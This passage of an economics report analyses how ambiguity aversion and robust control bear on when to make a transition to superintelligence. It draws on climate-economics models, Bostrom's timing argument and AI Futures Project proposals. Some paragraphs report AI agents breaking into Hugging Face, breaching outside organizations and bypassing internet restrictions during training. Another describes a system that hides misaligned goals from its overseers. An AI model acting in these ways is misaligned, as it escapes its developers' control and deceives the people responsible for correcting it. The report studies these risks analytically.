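Life tables measure ordinary mortality well. For a planner who counts the lives of people now alive, this removes the main reason for ambiguity aversion to favour haste. The transition risk is still disputed, so an ambiguity-averse planner takes more precaution, as in climate economics, which here means waiting longer.

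Ambiguity aversion may make a planner wait much longer. Suppose today's risk is 10% or 50% with equal probability, and safety work removes 10% a year. This example leaves out the value of life before the transition.

| Cost of waiting | Neutral | ξ = 1 | ξ = 10 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (ordinary mortality) | 4.1 years | 5.0 years | 8.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.1% a year (extinction only) | 34.1 years | 34.2 years | 34.5 years | 39.2 years |

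With ξ = 10, ambiguity aversion doubles the wait for the planner who counts existing lives and adds about five months for the one who counts only extinction. The effect is larger for the first planner because Bostrom's argument makes her more impatient, so she goes ahead while the transition is still dangerous and the models' estimates of the danger still differ.

Two things limit this result. First, disagreement about the pace of safety work can still bring the date forward, because with these numbers the changeover comes at 8 years, and the neutral planner waits that long only if today's risk is above about 45%. But at a risk of 30%, the pace has the weaker effect unless relative disagreement about it is about 2.5 times as wide. Second, only current mortality is well measured. A breakthrough against ageing, or the dangers from near-AGI systems that Bostrom describes, would change it by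 an unknown amount. In his scenarios, doubling the mortality rate when AGI becomes available shortens the best pause only modestly.

As with abatement, ambiguity aversion cannot push the date outside the range of dates that are best under the individual models. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with 10% progress, someone who is sure that today's risk is 20% waits eight months, and someone who is sure that it is 0.12% doesn't wait at all. If those were the only two views, even the most ambiguity-averse planner would go ahead within eight months. A longer delay would require a higher estimate of the risk or a different view of what is at stake.

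### How bad is extinction?

Under the smooth rule with a constant ξ, assigning extinction a utility of zero can affect the planner's decisions. The coefficient ξ measures curvature in proportion to the distance from zero, so moving the zero point makes the planner more or less averse to the same disagreement. In ordinary expected utility theory, the choice of zero point has no effect because adding the same number to every utility changes no decision.

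The directions worked out above don't depend on this choice, because adding a constant changes neither the order of the models nor the gains from waiting. But the size of the effect does depend on it, and in a close case so does the decision. Suppose extinction is worth half as much as success, perhaps because the planner values what humanity has already done. In the example with an unknown hazard, the planner with ξ = 1 then values waiting at 0.876 and going ahead at 0.875, so the reversal disappears.

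Climate economists often avoid the question because their models don't include extinction. With their usual coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of consumption $c$ is $-1/c$, which is always negative. The power function for φ given at the start of this report doesn't work for negative numbers, so Millner and colleagues switch to another form when that coefficient is above one:

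$$\varphi(U)=-\frac{(-U)^{1+\xi}}{1+\xi}$$

If extinction means zero consumption, its utility on this scale is minus infinity. Any plan that risks extinction would then be infinitely bad, and the planner couldn't compare a 1% risk with a 99% risk. She needs a finite value for extinction, and Jones's figures for the value of life imply a utility of −7 if today's living standard has a utility of −1.

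The two scales can represent identical preferences about known risks and still imply very different attitudes to ambiguity. Aversion is strongest when survival looks unlikely on the scale that starts from zero, and when survival looks likely on the negative scale. If the chance of survival is 10% in one model and 5% in another, a planner with ξ = 10 multiplies the relative weight of the worse model by about 1,000 on the first scale and by 1.6 on the second. If the chances are 99.9% and 95%, the factors are 1.7 on the first scale and 13 on the second.

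This matters because some people hold extremely bleak views. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book, according to the International Business Times, that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Suppose the planner gives 99% weight to a model with a 90% chance of survival, and 1% weight to a model with a 0.1% chance. A neutral planner treats this like a known survival chance of 89%. With ξ = 10, the planner on the negative scale treats it like a known chance of 40%, and the planner on the scale from zero treats it like one of 0.17%.

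If ξ is at least 1 and extinction has a utility of zero, a launch that is certain to cause extinction in one model has a value of minus infinity, however little weight the planner puts on that model. She waits if safety work can reduce the risk in that model. If it can't, every launch date has a value of minus infinity, so she never launches as long as life without superintelligence has some value. When ξ is below 1, a model with very little weight can't rule out a launch in this way. A rule that depends so heavily on whether ξ is 0.9 or 1.1 seems hard to defend.

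Outcomes worse than extinction cause a further difficulty because expected utility can then change sign. If failure is as bad as success is good, expected utility is positive at a transition risk of 45% and negative at 55%, and neither power form works for both signs. Lemoine and Traeger's version of φ also requires utility to keep the same sign.

An exponential φ accepts utilities of either sign, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the planner's choices. But multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as making the planner ten times as ambiguity-averse.

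## What robust control implies for the transition date

Robust control also uses an exponential φ, but a planner who distrusts every probability applies it to the final outcomes instead of to each model's expected utility. This matters a great deal for the transition date. If survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes, and the planner distrusts all the odds equally, her fear of being wrong doesn't move the date at all. (The derivations and numbers below are this report's own, except where a source is named.)

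### Survival or nothing

Let success be worth $W$ and failure nothing, whether failure comes from the transition or from another disaster during the wait. For a given date, let $F$ be the total chance of failure under the reference model. With a single θ for all the uncertainty, the robust value of that date is

$$-\theta\log\big[F+(1-F)e^{-W/\theta}\big]$$

This falls as $F$ rises, for any θ. The best date is therefore the one with the lowest $F$, which also maximises expected utility, $(1-F)W$. The imagined opponent multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{W/\theta}$ at every date, so every date looks worse but the ranking stays the same.

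Suppose going ahead now carries a 25% risk of failure. Waiting cuts that risk to 10%, but adds a 15% chance of losing everything in the meantime. The chance of success is 75% now and 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% after the wait, so a neutral planner waits. If $W/\theta=1$, the feared chance of failure is 47.5% for going now and 45.5% for waiting. If $W/\theta=3$, it is 87% and 86%. The planner is much more pessimistic in both cases but still waits.

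The same thing happened when φ was applied directly to survival and extinction, and a theorem explains why. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki 2011) shows that a robust planner ranks bets with unknown odds exactly as an expected-utility planner with utility $-e^{-u/\theta}$ would. When there are only two outcomes, every increasing utility function favours the higher probability of the better one, so an observer could not infer θ from such a planner's choice of date. Strzalecki notes that the observer would also need to see her choose among bets of another kind, such as bets with known odds.

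Climate policy can lead to outcomes between the best and worst cases. Consider the gamble used earlier to introduce robust control, with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 50, and suppose abatement could replace it with a sure 94. A neutral planner values the gamble at 95 and rejects the sure 94. A planner with θ = 50 values the gamble at 92.1 and accepts. Abatement works as insurance here because the planner can give up a little in good cases to avoid a large loss in bad ones. When the only outcomes are surviving and not surviving, the planner has no such middle outcome to choose.

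Climate damage also comes in many degrees. In the 2026 paper by Barnett and colleagues, the opponent shifts weight toward the steeper damage curves, raising the average steepness by about a quarter at θ = 0.1 and almost two thirds at θ = 0.05. Some researchers would prefer a fixed temperature limit to a damage curve, which Barnett and colleagues describe as an extreme damage function that becomes infinite above the limit. A planner who cared only about staying below the limit would again face just two outcomes, and θ would no longer affect climate policy either.

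### When fear does move the date

The result depends on the planner distrusting the estimates of both dangers equally. In the example, raising only the background loss from 15% to 20% lowers the chance of success after waiting to 0.72, below the 0.75 chance now, so the planner transitions now. Doubling only the odds of a failed transition raises that risk from 25% to 40% now and from 10% to 18% after the wait. The chance of success is then 0.60 now and 0.70 after the wait, which strengthens the case for waiting.

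A robust planner can treat the dangers differently by giving each its own θ. Let $q$ be the transition risk and $b$ the chance of losing everything during the wait. She first values the transition with $\theta_q$, then uses $\theta_b$ for the chance of never reaching it:

$$V_q=-\theta_q\log\big[q+(1-q)e^{-W/\theta_q}\big],\qquad V=-\theta_b\log\big[b+(1-b)e^{-V_q/\theta_b}\big]$$

If the two are equal, this reduces to the first formula. If she distrusts only the background odds, she goes now in the original example once $W/\theta_b$ reaches about 0.27.

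The table gives the best waiting time, in years, in the timing model with a transition risk of 30% today, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 1% a year. In the last two rows, the opponent chooses again every year, as in Barnett and colleagues' models.

| Planner | Neutral | $W/\theta=1$ | $W/\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts both dangers equally | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
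| Distrusts only the transition risk | 11.9 | 16.4 | 27.5 |
| Distrusts only the background hazard | 11.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Distrusts both, with a 1% discount rate | 5.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Distrusts both, with life before the transition worth a fifth of success | 14.2 | 13.4 | 12.8 |

The second and third rows agree with the smooth-ambiguity results. Which row applies depends on how well the planner knows each set of odds. A planner who counts the lives of people now alive can read the background hazard from life tables, so the second row applies and she waits longer. A planner who counts only extinction has no such table for either danger, so she has less reason to distrust one set of odds more than the other. The closer she comes to distrusting both equally, the less her distrust affects the date.

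The result no longer holds with discounting, because a later success is worth less than an earlier one and there are then more than two outcomes. The planner loses a share of the value she expects with each year of delay, and fear lowers that value relative to the value of further safety work, so she becomes less impatient. This holds for every θ because the discounting term in her stopping rule is never larger than a neutral planner's.

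Enjoying life before the transition has the opposite effect. It gives a neutral planner a reason to wait past the date with the best chance of survival. A moderately fearful planner gives survival more weight relative to another pleasant year, so she transitions sooner than the neutral planner. With the numbers in the table, a planner whose $W/\theta$ exceeds about 14 waits longer than the neutral planner, because failure seems so likely to her that she values this year's enjoyment more than a small improvement in her chances.

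Failures can also differ in how bad they are. Suppose, in the version with a 20% background loss, that people partly recover from a background disaster and keep a tenth of the value of success. A neutral planner still goes now, because going now is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.74. At $W/\theta=3$, the planner waits, because she values going now at 0.42 and waiting at 0.44. The opponent puts most weight on the worst outcome, extinction, which has a 25% chance if she goes now and an 8% chance if she waits. If background disasters were worse than a failed transition, her fear would be a reason to go sooner.

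### Fear grows with the stakes

The opponent distorts the risk more when the planner has more to lose. A 10% risk becomes 23% if $W/\theta=1$. If the value of success $W$ triples while $\theta$ stays fixed, $W/\theta$ rises to 3 and the same risk becomes 69%.

A value of θ therefore can't be carried over from climate economics. Part of the problem is that θ has the same units as utility, but the value doesn't carry over even when the units match. On the log-consumption scale of Barnett and colleagues' 2026 paper, Jones's value for a year of life makes extinction a loss of about 6. At θ = 0.1, the paper's milder level of fear, $W/\theta$ is about 60, so the opponent multiplies the odds of extinction by about $10^{26}$, which turns a chance of one in a trillion trillion into 99%.

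Choosing θ to suit the AI risk doesn't work either, because the planner would then have almost no fear of ordinary climate damage. A θ of 6 gives a more reasonable $W/\theta$ of 1 for extinction, but at that value she would treat a permanent loss of a fifth of consumption as only 4% more likely than in the reference model, compared with about nine times as likely at θ = 0.1.

If the planner distrusts both dangers equally, even θ = 0.1 leaves the date at 11.9 years. At the climate value of θ, a planner in the timing model who distrusts only the background hazard goes ahead immediately, while one who distrusts only the transition risk waits 88 years. The 88-year wait is close to the longest that any amount of distrust could produce in this case, because the acceptable risk never falls below $e^{-g/r}$, or about 0.005%.

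Changing φ does not easily prevent fear from growing with the stakes. Strzalecki compares rules that average a transformed utility over possible states with rules in which an opponent distorts the odds subject to an additive penalty. Apart from ordinary expected utility, only the exponential φ, with relative entropy as the penalty, belongs to both groups. A planner who wants a rule that belongs to both must accept this growing fear or choose a new θ for each decision.

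The planner could instead give the opponent a fixed budget of relative entropy, a variant Hansen and Sargent also introduced. According to Strzalecki, researchers usually use the penalty because it makes the mathematics easier. With two outcomes, a budget of about 0.073 lets the opponent raise a 10% risk to 23%, however much is at stake. A single budget for total failure also leaves the ranking of dates unchanged, unless failure is already so likely that the opponent can make it certain. The budget seems better for a decision about survival, although the planner still has to choose its size.

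### Choosing θ without a record

Detection-error tests need data, but the AI transition has no historical record and happens at most once. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent tie the amount of misspecification someone should fear to "his historical data record". *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) applies the same idea to ambiguity, in a setting where the decision maker faces the uncertainty repeatedly.

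Before the first attempt, a statistician trying to tell a 10% risk from a 69% risk can only guess, and is wrong half the time. Every θ therefore passes the test. After one attempt, the statistician would still be wrong 20.5% of the time, so a planner who required an error rate of at least 20% could not reject $W/\theta=3$, and by then the decision would already have been made. Barnett and colleagues (2020) consider only alternatives that are "disguised" from the planner, meaning that observation would not trivially reveal them. Every transition risk strictly between zero and one meets that condition before the first attempt.

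Strzalecki suggests measuring θ from Ellsberg-style bets, using how much a person would pay to swap an urn with an unknown mix of balls for one with a known mix. If someone considers an even bet on the unknown urn as good as a known 45% chance of the same prize, their θ is about 2.5 times the utility of the prize. When something a thousand times as valuable is at stake, $W/\theta$ is 400, and robust control multiplies the odds of losing it by $e^{400}$. Such experiments can show how people treat ambiguity about small prizes, but they would be a poor guide to choosing θ when survival is at stake.

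Partial evidence could help more. Safety tests are the most direct kind, if a system fails them about as often as the transition itself would fail, as Bostrom assumes in his testing variant. About 21 independent tests would then reduce the error in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 23% risk to 20%, which would let the planner reject values of $W/\theta$ above 1. Distinguishing 1% from 2.7%, the same distortion of a smaller risk, would take roughly 180 tests. Bostrom's assumption is strong, since a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and in that case no number of tests would reveal the true risk.

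Incidents with existing systems offer a second check. If a model predicts ten serious incidents in a year and twenty occur, its prediction was too low by a factor of two. For a small risk, $W/\theta=0.7$ would produce the same distortion. But these incidents involve weaker systems and failures that people survived, and the odds of a much larger failure may not change in proportion.

Forecasters' track records could supply a third. If events that forecasters call 10% likely happen 23% of the time, their error equals the distortion at $W/\theta=1$. This error gives $W/\theta$ directly, so the planner doesn't need to put a value on extinction. But most questions with known answers concern ordinary near-term events, and forecasters who do well on those may do badly on superintelligence.

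None of these would settle the size of θ. To choose the date, though, the planner mainly needs to know whether to distrust the odds of one danger more than the odds of the other. Comparing forecasters' errors on AI with their errors on pandemics or wars would address that question more directly than estimating θ again.

### A technology the planner wants

The clean-technology model is the closest analogue in climate economics to the arrival of advanced AI. In that model, moderate fear raises spending on research, which might suggest that fear is a reason to hurry.

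But the breakthrough in that model can only be beneficial. A successful AI transition might also end some background dangers, but the transition itself could be catastrophic.

To see the difference, add a chance $q$ that the breakthrough causes a loss $L$ instead of a gain $G$. The same equations then value a small extra chance of arrival, per unit of probability, at

$$\theta\Big[1-(1-q)e^{-G/\theta}-q\,e^{L/\theta}\Big]$$

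Suppose the chance of catastrophe, $q$, is 10% and the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, $G$. A neutral planner values the breakthrough's arrival at $0.8G$. For a more fearful planner, the value is $0.40G$ when $G/\theta=1$ and $-0.35G$ when $G/\theta=3$. Above about $G/\theta=2.2$, the value is negative and the planner would pay to prevent the breakthrough. Without the chance of catastrophe, the value would stay positive at every $\theta$.

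This calculation holds $G$ and $L$ fixed. If the planner also fears the world without the breakthrough, $G$ grows and $L$ shrinks, which makes arrival more attractive. The background hazard therefore matters a great deal for AI, but the clean-technology model includes only its own climate and economic risks. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such climate research omits pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes. They chose to study climate change without them, but agree that research on how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes could be valuable.

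## How much depends on the transition being a single irreversible step

The timing model gives the planner no recourse once the transition has happened. A climate planner can both learn before emitting more carbon and correct her policy afterwards. In a one-shot AI transition, she can only learn beforehand. (Numbers below without a named source are calculated here.)

### Learning before and correcting after

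Suppose today's transition risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and the planner has ξ = 1. If she goes ahead today and nobody can correct a failure, ambiguity lowers the value she places on going ahead by 0.029, on a scale where success is worth 1. As in the climate examples, recourse would make this reduction smaller. It would be only 0.0009 if people could contain four out of five failures before those failures did lasting harm.

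Learning beforehand doesn't have this effect. With safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 1%, a planner who can't find out whether the risk is 10% or 50% waits 11.9 years, and her chance of success is 86% or 75%, respectively. A planner who finds out at the start waits one year if the risk is 10% and 17 years if it is 50%, which gives her a 90% or 77% chance. Learning raises both chances, but it raises the higher one more. Before she learns the risk, the gap between the models is therefore wider than without learning, and the ambiguity premium is about 50% larger.

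Once the transition has happened, the AI planner is stuck with a fixed path, like the planner in Millner and colleagues' model. The large premia they found are therefore a better guide to how much ambiguity harms her than the tiny ones Jensen and Traeger found for a planner who keeps adjusting. Jensen and Traeger accept that today's carbon tax should be higher if later policymakers won't respond to bad news, but they question whether it makes sense to tax more now because better-informed people might fail to act later. That doubt doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to act.

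Losing the ability to correct failures makes ambiguity more costly, but it doesn't change whether ambiguity aversion favours an earlier or a later date. If people can contain the same share $c$ of failures under every model, the transition risk is $(1-c)$ times as high in each, so the models stay in the same order. When the models disagree only about today's risk, correction has the same effect on the choice of date as a head start on safety work of

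$$\frac1g\ln\frac{1}{1-c}\ \text{years}$$

At $g=10\%$, containing half of all failures brings the best launch date forward by 6.9 years, from 11.9 to 5.0 years for the neutral planner and from 14.6 to 7.7 years for the planner with ξ = 10. Ambiguity aversion adds 2.7 years with or without containment. So the large premia mostly concern the value of launching on a given date, and they don't imply an equally large change in the best date.

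### The irreversibility effect

An irreversible decision gives up the chance to act on later information, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. Its classic statements are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for a piece of land over two periods. The owner can preserve it ($d=0$) or develop it permanently ($d=1$). Let $B_1(d)$ be the benefit in the first period and $B_2(d,s)$ the benefit in the second, where $s$ is unknown until the second period starts. The two choices are worth

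$$V(0)=B_1(0)+\mathbb E\big[\max\{B_2(0,s),B_2(1,s)\}\big],\qquad V(1)=B_1(1)+\mathbb E\big[B_2(1,s)\big]$$

An owner who preserves the land can choose again after learning $s$. If she had to plan the second period without that knowledge, she would get only the better of the two averages. The difference is the *option value* of waiting:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{B_2(0,s),B_2(1,s)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb E[B_2(0,s)],\,\mathbb E[B_2(1,s)]\big\}\;\ge\;0$$

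Suppose developing a piece of land brings 10 now and 60 later, while preserving it brings nothing now and either 100 or 0 later, with equal probability. If the owner expects to learn nothing more about the value of preservation, she would develop now for a total of 70, because preserving now is worth at most 60, which she would get by developing later. If she expects to learn that value before choosing again, she would preserve now, because she could then keep the land preserved if that brings 100 and develop it for 60 if not, an average of 80.

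This owner is neutral to both risk and ambiguity, so option value depends on learning and is not an ambiguity premium. Fisher points out that postponing the decision would gain nothing if the owner learned nothing by waiting. The OECD accordingly lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information as the three conditions for option value.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

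In climate policy, waiting is also hard to reverse. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) describes two opposing effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and people can't quickly remove them if damage turns out to be worse than expected, whereas they can easily relax a policy that proves too strict. The possibility of worse damage therefore favours cutting emissions early. But abatement also requires long-lived equipment, and the possibility of mild damage favours waiting because people couldn't recover the equipment's cost.

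The second effect can be large. Pindyck (1998), *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a government that can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions when the social cost of pollution fluctuates. Uncertainty multiplies the social cost at which the government should act by $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, where $\gamma$ is above one and falls as the fluctuations grow. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and yearly fluctuations of 20%, $\gamma$ is 2, so the government should wait until the social cost is twice what the ordinary cost-benefit rule would require.

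Economists disagree about which effect is larger. Kolstad added learning to DICE in 1996 and found, according to Pindyck, that only the sunk cost of abatement mattered, because warming is slow enough for people to make up for a delay by cutting emissions slightly more later. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999), Narain and Fisher found roughly the opposite, using a model where accumulated gases can make a catastrophe more likely. But when they used a two-period model based on DICE in 2003, they found that the sunk cost of abatement had a much larger effect.

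Even the prospect of learning doesn't always favour early prevention. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find that scientific progress justifies earlier effort only if a measure of the planner's prudence is more than twice her absolute risk aversion. With constant relative risk aversion, this requires a coefficient η below one (derived here), so the value of 2 that climate economists often use doesn't meet the condition. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption over time, which in standard models means a high η.

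### What waiting buys in the AI case

The AI decision also has two irreversibilities. A failed transition can't be undone, which favours waiting. But people will die during the wait, and another disaster could destroy civilization, and those losses would be permanent too.

In Clarke and Reed's 1994 model, which Pindyck summarizes, a danger that policy can't affect weakens the case for caution. People should pollute less if pollution makes a catastrophe much more likely, but they should pollute more now if the chance of catastrophe is constant whatever they do, because the catastrophe will come sooner or later anyway. A constant background hazard gives the AI planner a similar reason to hurry.

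Safety work in the timing model would be beneficial even if the planner learned nothing about the risk, so its benefit is not option value. To isolate option value, suppose that safety work achieves nothing and that today's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Never making the transition is worth 0.60, and making it now is worth 0.70. If the planner first learns which risk is correct, she makes the transition at 10% but not at 50%, for an average of 0.75.

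The information is therefore worth 0.05, but only if it arrives soon enough. Ignoring what people enjoy while waiting, the neutral planner should wait up to 6.9 years for it if the background hazard is 1% a year, and up to 2.8 years if it is 2.5%. A planner with ξ = 1 would wait up to 9.1 and 3.6 years respectively, because the information helps her most under the model with the worse odds. If staying put were worth less than 0.5, the information would be worth nothing in this example, since she would go ahead whatever she learned.

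The information also has to come from something other than the catastrophe. In Narain and Fisher's 1999 model, delay has no option value because the catastrophe is final, so people can't adjust after learning that it has happened. Someone deciding about AI needs information from tests, research or weaker systems. Bostrom argues that once tests can provide it, the planner should choose a policy that responds to the results rather than a fixed date. He adds that this helps only if decision-makers are willing to change course in response to the results.

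### How much researchers can learn in advance

People disagree about whether waiting would produce this information. In advising people to hurry and then pause, Bostrom assumes researchers would learn most from the real system, by running it under controlled conditions, looking for ways it fails and using its abilities to speed up their own work. On this view, an early halt would expose people to years of background hazard and teach them relatively little.

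Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, is less confident that studying the real system would reveal the danger. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warns of failures that become obvious only when it is too late. A capable system with the wrong goals might realize that people would correct it and hide those goals until it no longer needed to.

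Hidden failures reduce the value of waiting. If the test in the last example never raises a false alarm but detects the 50% risk only half the time, the information is worth 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the neutral planner should wait at most 3.5 years for it at a hazard of 1%. If the test never detects the danger, waiting for the test only adds background hazard.

Kokotajlo nevertheless wants a much longer delay than Bostrom, because he also expects the safety work to take longer. He thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a very large number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers at about human level could do the work in a few years.

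So both men expect much of the useful work to happen after capable systems exist. They disagree about how much people could trust what they saw and how long the work would take. No data on superintelligent systems can settle this, but Kokotajlo's point about concealment is a good reason not to treat a run of passed tests as independent draws from an urn.

### One step or many

Bostrom says that his conclusions about a single launch should also apply to a more gradual process. That seems right if every step is permanent. If people can reverse some of the steps, they can undo some mistakes, which a single launch would not allow.

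The case for gradual deployment is that early failures are small enough to survive and teach people how to avoid larger ones. Events in 2026 give it some support, because they show that developers can notice some failures, stop and start again. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had breached outside organizations during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

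But the correction at OpenAI was incomplete. On September 20, after the restart, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause. These episodes also involved visible failures and systems that people could still switch off, so they provide little evidence about a system that hides its goals or has spread beyond its developer's control.

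Luisa Rodriguez put the gradualist case to Kokotajlo, asking why companies couldn't keep learning from incidents like the one at Hugging Face. He answered that failures can be hidden and that many changes are still to come. He expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. He is therefore counting on developers to correct mistakes between steps, but he thinks that a race leaves them too little time and that one of the steps may be irreversible.

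A point of no return need not involve extinction. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. If a small group took over, the people who survived might have no way to remove that group from power.

### A delay that people can undo

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, recommends deliberately slowing AI development. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year. AI would keep advancing during the delay until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at systems that outperform top human experts.

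One of the plan's four principles is reversibility. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, developers could race with 10 or even 100 times as much of it as before. Kokotajlo wants the parties to destroy the data centres built since the deal if that happens. In his plan, then, delay is also hard to reverse unless people prepare for it. (Destroying data centres would not erase what everyone had learned from the research that the plan requires companies to publish.)

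Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. This comparison treats that as the risk of a transition in 2040 and ignores the value of life before then. At a background hazard of 2.5% a year, the ten-year delay is worthwhile if a transition in 2030 would have a risk above 34%. For a planner who counts only extinction, at 0.07% a year, the threshold is about 16%. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people, so his own estimate is above both thresholds. Someone less worried about 2030 would presumably also expect a lower risk in 2040, which would lower both thresholds.

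Suppose the risk is 50% in 2030 and 15% in 2040 if the deal holds, but a collapse in 2040 leads to a faster race with a 70% risk. The planner with a 2.5% hazard should then accept the delay only if the deal has at least a 62% chance of holding. If destroying the new data centres brings the risk after a collapse back to 50%, the required chance falls to 41%. For the planner who counts only extinction, the same change lowers the required chance from 37% to about 1%. The 70% is invented, but reversibility matters a great deal for any planner who doubts that the deal will last.

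### Many small hazards

If the transition happens in steps and one unknown step is the point of no return, the AI problem takes the same form as Lemoine and Traeger's climate threshold. Suppose there are 100 equal steps in capability, any of which is equally likely to be that point, and full deployment takes 30 of them. The total risk is 30%, as in the main timing example. After $x$ safe steps, the hazard of the next one is

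$$h=\frac{1}{100-x}$$

which rises from 1.0% on the first step to 1.4% on the thirtieth. Capability has taken the place of temperature.

Smaller steps can make ambiguity aversion a much stronger reason to give up consumption for safety, but only if people can stop between them. Suppose φ is logarithmic and a catastrophe reduces welfare to 1% of its level without one. If the planner could take one step with a 1% hazard and then stop safely, she would give up 4.4 times as much present consumption as an ambiguity-neutral planner to reduce that hazard slightly. If she has to take all 30 steps, the ratio is only 1.17, the same as for a single leap with a 30% risk.

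Stopping is safe only if the background hazard is low and people can tell whether they have already crossed the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger's planner knows when she has crossed it, so she can treat every temperature reached without a crossing as safe. If an AI system could hide a failure, surviving a step would not prove that the step was safe, and people might stop at a seemingly safe level after passing the point of no return.

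## Whether a planner should be averse to ambiguity, and how strongly

Ambiguity aversion moved the transition date in many of the earlier examples. If the aversion is a mistake, the planner should ignore those shifts and use the ambiguity-neutral dates. If it is reasonable, she still has to decide how strong it should be, and laboratory experiments are a weak guide to that. (Numbers below without a named source are calculated here.)

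### The case for aversion

If a coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, there is good evidence that its probability of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about another coin might also assign it 50%, but only because they have no reason to favor either side. Expected utility theory treats the two coins alike. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that a rational person need not do so. In Berger and Bosetti's summary of the argument, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, such a person can calculate probabilities correctly but recognizes that the theory requires more information than she has.

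Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call climate change an "out-of-sample" problem because existing information reveals little about the effects of a rapid rise in greenhouse gases. Superintelligence is even further from anything people have observed. A single number from an expert can hide this lack of evidence. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, found that scientists violated the axioms behind such estimates, and attributed the violations to ambiguity in the scientists' knowledge.

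Gilboa and other economists also distinguish two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 170, so probably no transition date meets the objective standard and many meet the subjective one.

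Christian Traeger defends the smooth model with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the usual foundation of expected utility when the odds are known. Jensen and Traeger say that a planner can satisfy these axioms and still be ambiguity-averse if she separates well-founded probabilities from those she has little confidence in. She follows the axioms both within each model and across models, and rejects only merging the two kinds of probability into one lottery.

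These arguments permit ambiguity aversion but don't require it, because a planner with ξ = 0 satisfies the same axioms, and not knowing the odds is no more a reason for pessimism than for optimism.

### The case that it is an error

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behavior, such as avoiding free information. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a maxmin player bets on "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The host then offers to say whether the drawn ball is yellow before the player makes a final choice between that bet and "red or yellow".

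If the player hears that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between zero and two thirds and the chance of red is between one third and one, so she switches to red. But a player who expects to switch has in effect bet on "red or yellow" from the start, and the worst chance of winning that bet is one third. She would therefore accept a large cut in her two-thirds chance of winning to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

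Jensen and Traeger, like Millner and colleagues, use the recursive smooth model. It rules out plans that the planner would later abandon, but the planner can still dislike information. For example, if the urn holds either 15 or 45 black balls with equal probability, a recursive planner with ξ = 1 values the game at 0.667 without the announcement and 0.651 with it.

Information doesn't always have this effect. In the previous section, a test that revealed whether the transition risk was 10% or 50% was worth more to the averse planner than to the neutral one. The announcement in Ellsberg's urn is unwelcome because it turns a bet with known odds into one with unknown odds. A planner who refused partial safety evidence for that reason would make the error that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe.

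Ambiguity aversion could also be a sensible habit applied where it doesn't belong. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, notes that in a typical Ellsberg experiment somebody else knows the odds, and people have good reason to avoid bets against someone better informed. When he removed this imbalance but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. A regulator may have reason to worry about what an AI developer knows, but that is a reason to demand disclosure, and it doesn't apply to odds that nobody knows.

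Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, suggests that people may mistake ambiguity for extra risk. Take a bet that pays 1 or nothing, with an unknown chance of winning $P$ whose average is $\mu$. The variance of the payoff is

$$\mathbb E[P(1-P)]+\mathrm{Var}(P)=\mu(1-\mu)$$

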